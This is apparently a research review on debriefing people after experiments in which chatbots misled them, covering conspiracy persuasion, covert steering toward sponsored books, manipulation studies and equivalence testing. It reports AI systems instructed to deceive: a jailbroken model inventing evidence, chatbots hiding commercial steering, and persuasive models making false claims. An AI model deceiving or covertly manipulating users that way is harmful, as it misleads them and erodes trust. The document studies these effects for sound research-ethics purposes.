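Some indirect evidence suggests that a chatbot's corrections last longer than that. Costello's earlier experiment used DebunkBot, a chatbot that argues with people who already believe a conspiracy theory. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where he works, it lowered their belief by 20% on average, and two months later they were nearly as sceptical as they had been straight after the conversation. But those people had heard only the case against the theory from the chatbot. A debriefed participant has heard strong cases for and against it in the same half hour, and may later remember the claim about barium but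 forget what was wrong with it.

The researchers debriefed everyone whose chatbot had argued for the theory, so the study has no uncorrected group for comparison. Some of the fall in belief might have happened anyway, as the excitement of the conversation wore off. The effects of the written disclosure, the affirmation and the second conversation also can't be separated, because the researchers asked for a rating only after all three. A participant who learns that her chatbot was instructed to argue for the theory may drop much of her new belief before the second conversation starts. Half a century of perseverance experiments suggests that she wouldn't drop all of it, but those experiments used invented firefighters and false test scores rather than conversations with chatbots.

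The lack of an unexposed control group matters less in such a short session. The people whose chatbot argued against the theory can serve as a rough benchmark, because they got no correction in the first two experiments. With random assignment, they should have started with about the same beliefs as the debriefed participants. If the debriefing had erased the effect of the first conversation and then worked as well as an ordinary debunking chatbot, debriefed participants would have ended 12 or 13 points below where they began. They ended about 6 points above that level in Study 1 and almost 10 above it in Study 2.

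That gap may be a lasting effect of the deception, hidden because the correction pushed belief below its starting point. But the two conversations weren't equally persuasive to begin with. The researchers told the debunking chatbot to be as convincing as possible and allowed it to invent evidence, while the correcting chatbot had to keep to verifiable facts. The correction also came at the end of a long session, when participants had just learned that an AI had misled them.

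An ethics board might reasonably ignore the gap, since participants left believing less in a dubious theory than when they arrived. The gap matters more for participants' later beliefs. If the correction fades and some of the original persuasion remains, participants could, after a month, believe the theory more than they did before the experiment. Only a follow-up could rule this out.

The third rating also covered only the theory each participant had chosen. In Study 1, talking people into one theory had raised their belief in other common conspiracy theories that the conversation never mentioned. It had also raised their trust in AI by half a point on a seven-point scale, more than among people whose chatbot had argued against the theory. Participants rated the deceptive chatbot's arguments as stronger and found it more collaborative. The researchers measured general conspiracy beliefs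 and trust after the first conversation but not after the debriefing, and correcting one theory may not do much to reduce new belief in others.

Participants may have corrected their trust on their own, because people in the study by Smith and colleagues trusted AI assistants less after encountering a manipulative chatbot and receiving a disclosure. But here a second AI system delivered the correction, which may have restored some trust. Whether that is good depends on whether participants learned to check what chatbots tell them.

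### Why the rebuttal probably mattered most

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments on debunking conversations with 2,193 American adults who already believed a theory, all of whom had rated their chosen theory at 50 or higher. In the basic version, a chatbot countered the participant's belief with reasons and evidence. The researchers then changed one feature at a time to see which changes weakened the effect.

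Most of the changes made little difference. The conversation still reduced belief when participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, and when they told the AI to inform people rather than persuade them. Belief also fell when the AI's answers were half as long, and when participants got a single tailored message instead of a conversation.

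The only change that substantially weakened the effect was telling the AI to persuade people without factual evidence or arguments. The AI still told these participants that the theory was false. When the researchers analysed the conversations, larger falls in belief were associated with factual argument rather than with rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy.

The version without evidence, much like a standard debriefing, tells people that something is false without giving them a reason to think so. Its weak results add to the evidence for specific corrections. They also suggest that the written disclosure by Costello and colleagues, which came before any rebuttal, would have achieved less on its own than the full debriefing did.

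Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them doesn't seem to spoil its argument. This is reassuring because researchers can't hide that a debriefing is meant to change the participant's mind. However, nobody in *Just the Facts* had just been tricked by an AI system. People who have may be less willing to listen to another one, and we can't tell from these experiments how much less.

The evidence that the changes made little difference is also limited. The researchers planned the first experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a halved effect in each altered version. Most of the altered groups ended up slightly smaller than planned, at about 130 people each, so the experiment could easily have missed a change that reduced the effect by a quarter. The comparison between a conversation and a single message is more reliable because each group had more than 330 people.

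### Whether a chatbot makes a good debriefer

A single tailored message would solve practical problems if it works as well as a conversation. Every participant would see the whole correction, including people who want to leave quickly. Researchers could run the message through an automated fact-check before anyone reads it, and email it to people who closed the browser early.

In a live conversation, researchers can check what the debriefing chatbot wrote only after the participant has read it. An ethics board can approve the chatbot's instructions but not the words each participant will see. In Study 1, the researchers debriefed participants with the same jailbroken model that had invented evidence on request, but gave it different instructions. Such instructions can make a model more accurate. When Costello and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate information in Study 3,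 the average accuracy score of its claims for the conspiracy theories rose from 77 to 90 out of 100. A score of 90 still leaves room for mistakes, and a debriefing should not give participants new false claims while correcting the old ones.

The correcting chatbot's instructions also assumed that the participant's theory was false, describing the participant as someone exposed to "false conspiracy claims from a misaligned AI". That description fits most conversations about chemtrails, but participants chose their own theories, and the paper points out that not all conspiracy theories are false. Topics included the assassination of John F. Kennedy, on which people can hold a range of views without being misinformed, and COVID-19, whose origin scientists have disputed. A chatbot that assumes a theory is false may argue someone out of reasonable uncertainty, so for some participants, part of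 the drop below the starting point may have been an overcorrection.

One way to limit this would be to tell the chatbot to correct the specific false claims and then describe the evidence, including what is still unresolved. This would probably lower the average effect, but that is worth accepting when the purpose is to return people to the views they held before the experiment.

True but misleading statements are harder for a debriefer to address than false ones. Yet belief fell substantially after the debriefing even in Study 3, where the chatbot had mostly kept to accurate claims. The second chatbot probably supplied context and counterarguments as well as corrections, which fits the finding that relevant evidence produces most of the change in belief. Researchers who replace it with a list of false statements may lose the effect of that added material without noticing.

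### Keeping a sponsored book

A debriefing can give people evidence about chemtrails because beliefs about them can be true or false. That doesn't apply to a choice such as which novel to pick, since a person who followed a chatbot's advice may like the book. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens to such a choice after disclosure.

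They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks and asked each to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles. The researchers secretly chose a random fifth of the books that each participant saw to be "sponsored". Some people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. Others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one chat condition, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. In the other three, the researchers told it to steer people towards sponsored books. One of these added no further restriction, one added a visible "Sponsored" label and a warning, and one told the chatbot to hide the steering.

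Participants then chose between keeping the book they had picked and taking a one-dollar bonus. In the debriefing, they learned what the experiment was about and which books were sponsored, and then they chose again. Their bonus depended on this final choice, so they had a reason to choose what they wanted rather than what they thought the researchers expected.

| Condition | Picked a sponsored book | Kept the book before disclosure | Change after disclosure (points) | Switched to cash | Switched to the book |
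|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 33.1% | −1.2 | 10 | 5 |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 30.3% | −3.2 | 14 | 1 |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 37.6% | −5.2 | 26 | 5 |
| Chatbot persuades, with label and warning | 55.5% | 38.8% | −5.0 | 23 | 3 |
| Chatbot persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 38.2% | −5.2 | 24 | 3 |

The drop after active persuasion looks small partly because only people who had kept the book could give it up. Of those people, roughly one in six switched to cash in the three persuasion conditions (73 of about 460), compared with one in thirteen in the search condition (10 of about 133). The fall in the search condition could be due to chance, so asking people the same question twice probably didn't produce the larger falls. The difference of about four points between the search and persuasion conditions also looks real, but the two-point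 difference between searching and using a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first could easily be due to chance.

Salvi and colleagues had predicted that disclosure would change nothing. They interpret the drop as a reaction against manipulation, but they put more weight on how many people kept their choice. They think the chatbots had produced genuine conviction, which mostly survived the disclosure. If so, the result is a warning about debriefing, because five in six people kept acting on a choice that a chatbot may have steered them into, even after the disclosure.

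The other possible explanation is that these participants simply liked the book. The researchers chose the sponsored titles at random from the highly rated results of a search for what each participant had asked for, so learning that a book was sponsored gave participants no information about its quality. In the study by Smith and colleagues, ratings of a chatbot's advice fell after disclosure, but that chatbot had been steering people towards something harmful. Those people had much more reason to reconsider than a reader who asked for a thriller and got a decent one.

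The experiment doesn't show which of these readings is right, mainly because the second choice measured the wrong thing. Persuasion had a large effect on which book people picked, but before the disclosure, the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar didn't differ significantly between any two conditions. There was therefore no detectable effect on this measure for the debriefing to reverse. Participants also couldn't switch books, so a person who wished after the debriefing that she had picked another could only keep the sponsored book or take the dollar.

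The one-dollar offer was also a coarse measure of how much participants valued their books. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, so someone who valued hers at six dollars before the disclosure and three dollars after it would still keep it, and the data would not show the change. The researchers chose the low sum because almost everyone took the cash when they offered two dollars in a pilot. But even with one dollar, nearly two thirds of participants took the cash straight away, and their second choice is weak evidence of how persuasion had affected them.

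The figures also combine people who picked a sponsored book with people who didn't. In the condition with unrestricted persuasion, almost 40% chose an unsponsored book, and the disclosure mattered little to them. If all 26 people who gave up their book in that condition had picked a sponsored one, and if people who picked sponsored books had kept their books as often as everyone else, then about 28% of them changed their minds, rather than one in six. That is an upper estimate, but it shows how much the result depends on separating the two groups, which the published tables of the change don't do.

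After the disclosure, between 32% and 34% of people in the three persuasion conditions kept their book, almost the same as the 31.8% in the search condition. This is weak evidence that the debriefing removed whatever extra attachment the chatbots had created, and equally weak evidence that some influence remained, because a difference between two of these groups has a margin of error of nearly seven points either way.

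The result for the group that saw the "Sponsored" labels is the most puzzling, because these people knew or could have known which books were sponsored, yet as many of them changed their minds as in the other persuasion conditions. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the debriefing was more informative than the labels because it described the experiment as a study of manipulation. People may also have missed the labels, since only about 40% of this group reported any bias in the recommendations. If the first explanation is right, some of the change in all the chat conditions came from annoyance at the researchers' scheme rather than from a new view of the book. A debriefing that annoys people into throwing away a book they would have enjoyed also fails to return them to where they started.

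The way the chatbots persuaded people makes their influence hard to undo. They praised the sponsored books and sometimes embellished their reputations, but people's choices were more closely linked to how the chatbots described the other books. Warnings and caveats about those books were the strongest predictors of picking a sponsored one, followed by flat descriptions that gave no reason to read them. Telling participants which book was sponsored alerts them to the praise, but they may still believe the other four were dull because nobody has told them what was good about those books. A corrective debriefing would have to show participants fair descriptions of all five and let them choose again.

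## How other experiments with misleading AI debriefed their participants

Few researchers who expose people to misleading AI ask them anything after debriefing them. Costello and colleagues did ask for a third belief rating, and Salvi and colleagues let people choose again between a book and a dollar. The content of the debriefings also varies a good deal.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz while a chatbot, or a person hoping for a cash bonus, argued for right or wrong answers. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues, 2026), Polish students read health advice written by an AI system, some of which was pseudoscience. The table compares these two studies with six others.

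| Study | Participants | Misleading content | Contents of the debriefing | Questions after the debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India | Advice from a chatbot with a covert goal | A video and a text | A mandatory comprehension quiz |
| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | 1,035 people in Britain and the US | Advice from a chatbot, in some groups with a hidden incentive | The incentive and the purpose of the study | None reported |
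| Smith and colleagues | 488 Americans | Advice from a chatbot steering people towards something harmful | The manipulation and its aim, then the purpose of the study | Ratings of the advice, change of opinion, trust in AI assistants |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,242 and 559 Americans in two studies | Arguments for wrong quiz answers | Whether the persuader was a person or an AI, and the correct answers | None reported |
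| Rządeczka and colleagues | 99 students in Poland | A dialogue containing false health claims | Which content was pseudoscience, why it was wrong, and learning materials | None reported |
| Jones and colleagues | Psychology undergraduates | A chatbot arguing for wrong answers | The chatbot's instructions and all the correct answers | No new confidence rating |
| Costello and colleagues | 3,996 Americans | A chatbot arguing for a conspiracy theory | A disclosure, an affirmation and a corrective conversation | Belief in the theory |
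| Salvi and colleagues | 2,012 American ebook readers | A chatbot promoting sponsored books | The purpose of the study and which books were sponsored | A second choice between the book and a dollar |

In all eight experiments, participants answered the last question in the same session as the deception. Liu and colleagues list the lack of a later measurement as a limitation of their study.

Researchers also differed in whether and how they warned participants before the deception. Jones and colleagues and Costello and colleagues both gave a warning. Liu and colleagues told quiz takers that their partner could be a person or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful". Smith and colleagues report no warning before the conversation.

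The warning in the quiz didn't fully protect people from being misled. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right, while those partnered with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 55% right on the questions where it argued for the wrong answer. Nobody took the quiz with a persuader and no warning, so the warning may still have helped somewhat.

### Correct answers without the reasons

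A quiz makes correction easy because each question has an answer that researchers can print. In the study by Liu and colleagues, each participant answered ten two-option questions. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question, so the same partner gave both good and bad advice in one session. Participants can use a list of correct answers to see which advice to discard, whereas a general statement that the partner had sometimes been misleading would have left them doubting everything it told them.

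The list doesn't address the arguments, however. One question asked whether Luther was the first name of the man who began the Reformation in Germany. Claude, assigned the wrong answer, claimed that Martin was a middle name. When the quiz taker asked for documents, Claude cited the registers of the monastery in Erfurt, which it said had listed him as "Brother Luther". The quiz taker later learned that the right answer was "false", but could easily go on believing the claim about the registers.

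That hardly matters for Luther's first name, but the second study, which used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, added twelve claims about conspiracies. Half were true, such as that the CIA tested LSD on unwitting citizens, and half were false, such as that COVID vaccines affect fertility and somebody is covering this up. A model assigned the wrong answer therefore had to deny a documented scandal or argue for a cover-up that never happened. The debriefing gave the correct answers to these questions, as it did for the capital of Vanuatu.

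Clayton and colleagues found that a plain debriefing worked fairly well on harmless myths but much less well on vaccine misinformation. If that carries over, the list was good enough for most of the quiz but had too little detail for the questions that matter most outside it. Adding a few sentences of evidence on each conspiracy claim would have taken little work, because everyone's claims came from the same set of twelve.

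Some questions in the first study had no answer yet, such as whether air quality in Los Angeles would be better in two weeks. Liu and colleagues left these out of the debriefing. They used the answers to score the quiz once they were known, but don't report sending them to participants. Even on the day of the study, it would have helped to explain that the persuader's side was chosen at random, so its confidence was no evidence about what would happen.

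The debriefing also corrected a mistake the researchers hadn't intended to cause. Of the participants whose human partner gave an opinion, 51% thought they had been talking to an AI. Without the disclosure, these people would have left with a wrong idea of what AI persuasion is like.

### Explaining what was wrong

Rządeczka and colleagues gave a fuller correction. Each student read one of three dialogues that GPT-4 had written about exercise and mental health. One was accurate. Another made plausible-sounding claims, for example that exercise can completely replace psychotherapy in clinical depression. The third described fictional processes, including electromagnetic fields from contracting muscles that "realign neural pathways". The debriefing identified the pseudoscience, explained the errors and gave students material on judging health information, including some from the Polish Academy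 of Sciences.

This debriefing is close to what the research on corrections recommends, but nobody can tell whether it worked, because the researchers never asked students what they believed about exercise and depression, either before the dialogue or after the debriefing. They instead asked how credible the dialogue was and how far students agreed with it. Students who read the plausible false version rated its credibility at 3.7 out of 7, against 5.3 for the accurate one, and their agreement averaged 4.1, about the middle of the scale. These ratings don't show how much the dialogue changed students' beliefs or how much of any change remained after the debriefing.

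The plausible false dialogue probably needed correcting most, since a depressed student might act on it. Students rated it about as credible as the one with the electromagnetic muscles, and the small difference could be due to chance. They were not significantly less willing to share the false dialogues than the accurate one, though with 33 people in each group the study could have missed a moderate difference. A debriefing about false health claims should therefore ask people not to share them, which takes only one sentence.

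### Hidden aims and one-sided advice

Researchers can't give participants a list of correct answers when the advice concerns a decision without a single right answer. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, people asked GPT-4o questions such as whether they should start investing. The researchers then measured how much participants agreed with a related statement, such as that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial. They could tell participants that the chatbot had a commercial motive, but that would give them no new information about risk.

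Some participants in that study had a chatbot with a hidden *prosocial* aim: it secretly steered them towards their own wellbeing. They had also been deceived, so the researchers owed them an explanation. But if such a chatbot persuaded someone to work less, and she was better off for it, a debriefing that made her reject the advice would not help her. It would be better to tell her about the steering and then give her the ordinary reasons for and against working less, so that she can decide again.

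All three groups in the Google DeepMind study got a biased selection of arguments. The researchers told the chatbot in one group to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it a covert goal but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive people. The comparison group read information cards that the researchers had chosen to favour one option. A debriefing that listed only false statements would therefore miss much of what had misled participants, who also needed to see the arguments that the researchers had left out.

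Before the debriefing, participants then made decisions based on what they had learned, including one about money. Letting them revise the money decision afterwards would be fair to them. It would also show whether the debriefing had changed anything, but only if the chatbot had influenced the original decision, which was the weak point of the book experiment.

### Understanding, distrust and belief

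Google DeepMind's participants had to take a comprehension quiz after the video and the text. This is better than a closing page or an "I affirm" button, which people can get past without reading. But a quiz tests only whether people understood the debriefing, and everyone in the firefighter experiments would have passed one.

Smith and colleagues had people rate the advice from 1 to 7 just before and just after the disclosure. The table gives the average ratings, with the change in brackets, for people who saw the chatbot's manipulative phrases flagged during the conversation and for those who didn't.

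| Statement about the advice | No flags (250 people) | Flags during the chat (238 people) |
|---|---|---|
| It was accurate | 4.91 → 3.93 (−0.98) | 3.76 → 3.15 (−0.61) |
| It was well-rounded | 4.54 → 3.66 (−0.88) | 3.20 → 2.73 (−0.47) |
| It was biased | 4.30 → 5.28 (+0.98) | 5.55 → 5.85 (+0.30) |
| It could help with my situation | 4.74 → 4.09 (−0.66) | 3.70 → 3.29 (−0.41) |
| I plan to act on some of it | 4.24 → 3.63 (−0.61) | 3.23 → 2.81 (−0.42) |

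After the disclosure, people who had not seen the flags lowered their opinion of the advice by 0.6 to 1 point and rated it one point more biased. They still thought better of it than people who had seen the flags on all five questions. The gap between the two groups in whether they planned to act on the advice shrank from 1.0 to 0.8 points.

Both groups now knew that the researchers had told the chatbot to manipulate them. Perhaps learning this at the end has less effect than learning it during the conversation, when a person can still push back. The flags were also more specific, because they pointed to particular phrases while the disclosure covered the whole conversation. That would fit the evidence that specific corrections work better than general ones, though we can't separate the effects of timing and detail from this experiment.

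None of these five ratings measures agreement with the claims the chatbot was meant to change people's minds about, such as "Companies generally act in users' best interests" or that overworking can lead to better outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 100, that agreement rose by 15.3 points among people without flags and by 3.3 points among people with them. Smith and colleagues measured it right after the conversation but not again after the disclosure. People without flags later thought less of the advice, but it is not known whether their agreement with the claims also fell.

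Participants who came to think the advice was biased may not have discounted it, because people can hold on to a belief after its source is discredited, which is called belief perseverance. A participant may decide that the chatbot was manipulative and still find that its point about overtime makes sense, because it seems to fit a colleague of hers. There is some hint in the ratings that people's opinion of the chatbot can differ from what they do with its advice. Before the disclosure, the flags lowered trust in the chatbot's good intentions by 0.84 standard deviations but the intention to follow its advice by only 0.52.

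Later in the study, Smith and colleagues asked whether learning the hidden aim had changed participants' opinion "about the agent and/or the information it provided". Participants could truthfully answer yes if they had dropped the belief, but also if they still held it and now distrusted the chatbot. Repeating the belief slider would have distinguished these cases and taken only a few seconds.

Smith and colleagues write that researchers must avoid probes that cause long-term harm, and they cite *The Hidden Puppet Master* as evidence that such chatbots produce short-term changes in belief. But that study also took its final rating straight after the conversation, so although it shows that beliefs change quickly, it didn't measure how long the changes last.

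Participants also rated their trust in AI systems generally. People without flags agreed less that AI assistants are honest about what they are trying to do (from 5.0 to 4.5), but hardly changed their view that assistants have users' best interests in mind (4.60 to 4.54). The flagged group's agreement that assistants have users' best interests in mind fell from 4.6 to 4.2. It seems that people can learn that one chatbot worked against them without concluding much about others.

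Three of the eight target statements were about AI, such as whether it can provide emotional support. A fall in trust may be partly a fall in the planted belief for participants who discussed those statements, but it isn't evidence of such a fall for those who discussed topics like overwork or paid dating services.

### Falsehoods nobody planned

In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew that they were misleading people, even if they didn't know every false sentence in advance. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied persuasion, and the falsehoods were a by-product. The researchers had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to be persuasive. One of the most effective instructions was to supply facts and evidence, which sounds like good practice.

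Under this instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the others. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers assess 466,769 claims, and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate. At that rate, a person who read 25 claims would have seen about seven inaccurate ones, even though nobody had told the chatbot to lie.

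Rules on deception are written for researchers who decide to deceive, so they fit badly when AI text misleads participants unintentionally. In that case researchers have no deliberate deception to disclose and arguably nothing to apologise for. But a false claim does the same damage whether or not anyone intended it, so the duty to correct it doesn't obviously depend on intent. The American Psychological Association's duty to correct misconceptions is little help because it covers only those researchers know about, which gives them a reason not to fact-check their transcripts.

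A better test is whether the falsehoods were foreseeable. Given these results, anyone who tells a language model to be as persuasive as possible should expect some of its evidence to be wrong. Costello and colleagues found that telling a model to be accurate helps but doesn't guarantee accuracy, so the Google DeepMind group's chatbot may also have made a few errors, even though it was told not to invent misinformation.

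There are reasons to expect less of the debriefing here than in an experiment that plants a falsehood on purpose. People run into chatbot errors every day, and most of the questions were matters of political opinion, so there is no correct view to restore. Nobody could have checked more than 91,000 conversations by hand before the participants left. An automated check is feasible, and GPT-4o's counts of checkable claims correlated closely with those of human fact-checkers (0.87). But counting claims is easier than judging whether they are true, and a checker that marked true statements as false would create new misconceptions while correcting old ones.

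My own view doesn't belong in a rulebook, but a modest standard seems workable. Researchers would tell all participants that the chatbot was set up to persuade them and may have got facts wrong, then send each person the claims that a careful check found to be false. This would correct the facts while leaving participants to form their own opinions.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured the problem and published their results, which is more than most persuasion studies do, and they contacted some participants again. One month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate change in opinion remained. True claims also contributed to that change, so its persistence doesn't show that people remembered the false ones. It does show that the effect of a few minutes' conversation can last long enough to make a correction worth sending the next day, or even the next week.

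## How a study can show that its correction worked

Any check on a correction centers on a third belief rating, like the one Costello and colleagues took after their debriefing, but that rating is hard to interpret alone. A participant may give a low rating because the correction worked, because she is being polite, or because she would have changed her mind anyway.

### A design in six parts

Suppose researchers test whether a chatbot can persuade people that a vaccine causes migraines, and must then show that the study left nobody misled. They could randomly divide participants into three groups and have everyone rate the claim from 0 to 100.

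| Group | At the start | Conversation | Straight after it | Debriefing | After the debriefing | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misled, asked early | Rating | Deceptive chatbot | Rating | Full correction | Rating | Rating |
| Misled, asked late | Rating | Deceptive chatbot | No rating | Full correction | Rating | Rating |
| Unexposed control group | Rating | Chatbot on another subject | Rating | Purpose of the study | Rating | Rating |

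The rating at the start lets researchers measure how far each person moved. Researchers who cared only about averages could do without this rating, because random assignment makes the groups alike on average. But without it, they couldn't tell whether a participant who finished at 70 had been misled or had already held that view.

Participants who see the same statement at the start and again later may guess what the experiment is about. *Strategies to correct vaccine misinformation on social media for pregnant women* describes a study that avoided this by asking different but related questions before and after, which makes it hard to calculate how much each person changed. Smith and colleagues had participants rate eight statements at the beginning, before the other attitude questions, and used only one as the target. This method suits a verification study better because it hides the target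 and keeps the question the same.

The unexposed control group matters most a month later, when a news story about the vaccine could have moved everybody.

Clayton and colleagues randomly varied when people first answered after the conversation, which shows whether answering changes what people say next. Someone who has just put her belief at 64 may stay near 64 to seem consistent, or she may drop sharply because a repeated question suggests that the researchers expect a change. If misled people give similar ratings after the debriefing whether or not they were asked before it, the earlier question probably didn't affect their answers.

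Clayton and colleagues asked each participant only once, which is enough to compare groups. Here everyone answers again after the debriefing, so the researchers can find the individuals it didn't help. The follow-up a month later shows whether corrected beliefs have reverted.

The last part is a further correction for any participant whose rating is still above a threshold the researchers set in advance, such as 10 points above her first rating. Greene and colleagues cite evidence that several retractions work better than one. The second correction shouldn't just repeat the first. Researchers could ask the participant which argument still convinces her and answer that one. They can only offer this correction, and Greene and colleagues warn against appearing to dictate what participants believe.

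### What a non-significant difference leaves open

Suppose the misled groups finish two points above the control group, and the difference isn't statistically significant. This doesn't show that their beliefs returned to normal. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, warns that the study may just have been too small to tell. A smaller study is more likely to miss a remaining difference, which makes its debriefing look successful.

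Greenspan and Loftus reported that their longer debriefing eliminated the effect of the misinformation about the stolen camera, based on a non-significant test (p = 0.597). They measured the link between being misled and giving the false answer with phi, which is 0 when there is no link. Phi was 0.38 without a debriefing and 0.04 after the longer one. That is clearly an improvement, but with 148 students the margin of error is about 0.16 either way, so the true value could be as high as 0.2. On the jacket question, Greenspan and Loftus counted phi values of 0.17 to 0.19 as misinformation effects that had survived.

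### Testing for recovery

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researchers assume that a meaningful residual effect remains, and the data have to rule it out. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, set out the usual procedure for psychologists, called "two one-sided tests":

1. Before collecting data, the researchers fix a margin, the smallest residual effect they would care about, for example 5 points.
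2. They test whether the difference between the misled and control groups is reliably below +5.
3. They test whether it is reliably above −5.
4. They claim recovery only if the difference passes both tests.

An equivalence test at the 5% level amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the test combines two one-sided tests, each allowing a 5% error rate at its own end of the interval.

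The table compares three studies of different sizes that each find a 2-point difference, with an assumed standard deviation of 22 points for individual changes in belief.

| People per group | 90% interval for the difference | Significantly different from zero? | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | −2.9 to 6.9 | No | Not shown |
| 430 | −0.5 to 4.5 | No | Yes |
| 3,900 | 1.2 to 2.8 | Yes | Yes |

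The ordinary test would lead to the same conclusion for the smallest and middle studies, though only the middle one provides any evidence about recovery. The largest study found a real residual effect and showed that it is small.

The figure of 22 points comes from the power analysis by Smith and colleagues, who took it from earlier work with the same measure. It describes how much people's changes in belief vary, so it applies to comparisons of changes between groups, not to raw ratings. It seems a reasonable guess for other studies too, since the confidence intervals in the first experiment by Costello and colleagues imply roughly 17 points for people talked into a theory and 24 for people talked out of one.

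Researchers can work out how many people they need from the same ingredients. If there is truly no difference, and they want a 90% chance of showing it at the 5% level, the number per group is

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.645)² × (22 / margin)² ≈ 21.6 × (22 / margin)².

One 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level and the other from the 90% chance of success, because the 10% chance of failure is split between the two tests. A study needs about 105 people per group for a margin of 10 points, 420 for 5 points, 1,160 for 3 points and 2,600 for 2 points.

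By comparison, Smith and colleagues calculated that 130 people per group would give them an 80% chance of detecting the difference they expected their warnings to make. A study big enough to measure persuasion can therefore be much too small to show that its correction worked.

These numbers are also optimistic. If a 2-point effect really remains after debriefing, showing that it is under 5 points takes about 920 people per group rather than 420. Dropout before the follow-up raises the number further. In *Debriefing works*, about 41% of participants came back after a week. At that rate, researchers would need to start with more than 1,000 people per group to end with 420.

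### Who sets the margin

Costello and colleagues didn't fix margins in advance. For each null result, they report the end of the 95% confidence interval farther from zero as the bound. In their first experiment, for instance, the chatbot's effect when talking people into a theory differed by 1.5 points from its effect when talking them out of one, with an interval from −0.95 to 4.01, so the data rule out a difference much larger than 4 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a paper on a different subject that calculates its bounds in a similar way, calls them "exclusion bounds" and not declarations of equivalence. That is the right way to read these bounds too, because whether 4 points is small enough is a separate question.

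*Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) points out that researchers often can't justify the margin they fix beforehand, yet the guarantee against false claims of equivalence holds only for that margin. One solution, used in medicine, is to base the margin on patients' reports. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, where doctors treat a difference of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale as the smallest that matters, because that is where patients start to say they feel "slightly better" rather than the same.

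Nobody seems to have done this for planted beliefs in the debriefing literature, but it could work in a similar way. Researchers could ask people how far their rating would have to move before they felt they had changed their mind, or measure how large a shift in rating accompanies a change in willingness to be vaccinated.

Researchers shouldn't choose the margin alone, because a wider one saves them money. Moving from 3 points to 5 cuts the sample by almost two thirds. The ethics board could approve the margin with the rest of the plan, after hearing from people like the participants. The board should also compare the margin with the shift in belief that the experiment is expected to cause. The chatbot in the first experiment by Costello and colleagues raised belief by 13.6 points, so a debriefing that left more than a third of that in place could pass a 5-point test. The published results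 should include the whole interval, so that a reader who thinks 5 points is too many can apply a stricter margin.

Even a strict margin applies only to the average. Suppose 21 people in a group of 420 are still 40 points above where they began, and everyone else has fully recovered. The group average is then only 2 points too high, and the study would probably pass a test with a 5-point margin.

To estimate how many people remain misled, researchers can count how many in each group finish above the threshold for a further correction. Some will get there by chance. If ratings varied randomly with a standard deviation of 22 points without any deception, about a third of the control group would end at least 10 points above their first rating. Ratings probably vary less than that in people whom nobody has tried to persuade, and the control group will show how much they vary. If 12% of the control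 group and 17% of the misled groups are over the threshold, about one in twenty people in the misled groups are probably still misled. Researchers can't tell which of the 17% these are, so all of the 17% should get the further correction.

### Polite answers and missing people

Costello and colleagues cite evidence that people in online experiments rarely adjust their answers to suit the researchers' hypothesis. This gives little reassurance about debriefing, because a debriefing tells participants the right answer, whereas they usually have to guess the hypothesis.

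Researchers can make the polite answer less obvious. In the follow-up, they can place the claim among several others without mentioning the debriefing. They can also ask about something that depends on the belief, such as whether the participant would recommend the vaccine to a friend. Answers to such questions can differ from slider ratings. In a study by Costello and colleagues, a chatbot raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory but had little effect on what they were willing to share in mock social media posts. A third option is to show the affirmation to only half of the misled participants. If it lowers ratings on the day but not a month later, it probably led participants to agree with the correction without changing what they believed.

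People who leave early are a harder problem because they may never see the correction. Greene and colleagues recommend a prominent exit button that leads to the full debriefing, and they have published sample code for one. For studies in several parts, they suggest getting permission at the start to send everyone a link to the debriefing through the recruitment platform. They have had a surprising amount of positive feedback on this from participants and no complaints.

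Participants who drop out also distort the results. If one in ten leaves with the entire 14-point shift in belief and everyone else recovers fully, the average remaining effect across all participants is 1.4 points, but those who finished will show none. Researchers should report how many people left after the deception and check whether those whose belief had risen most were more likely to leave. In the shopping-centre study, Greene, Ryan and colleagues found that people with a false memory dropped out no more often than others, but couldn't rule out that the people who felt most aggrieved had stayed away.

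Letting participants withdraw their data creates a similar bias. Greenspan and Loftus removed nine people from one study and five from the other because they withdrew their data. These numbers are small, and Greene and colleagues think the duty to participants outweighs the bias. But the people who withdraw may be the ones for whom the debriefing went worst.

### Corrections that go too far

If a claim is plainly false, researchers only need to show that belief in it isn't too high after the debriefing. Testing only that side of a 5-point margin takes about 330 people per group, instead of about 420 for both sides. If the claim has some truth in it, they also need to show that belief isn't too low.

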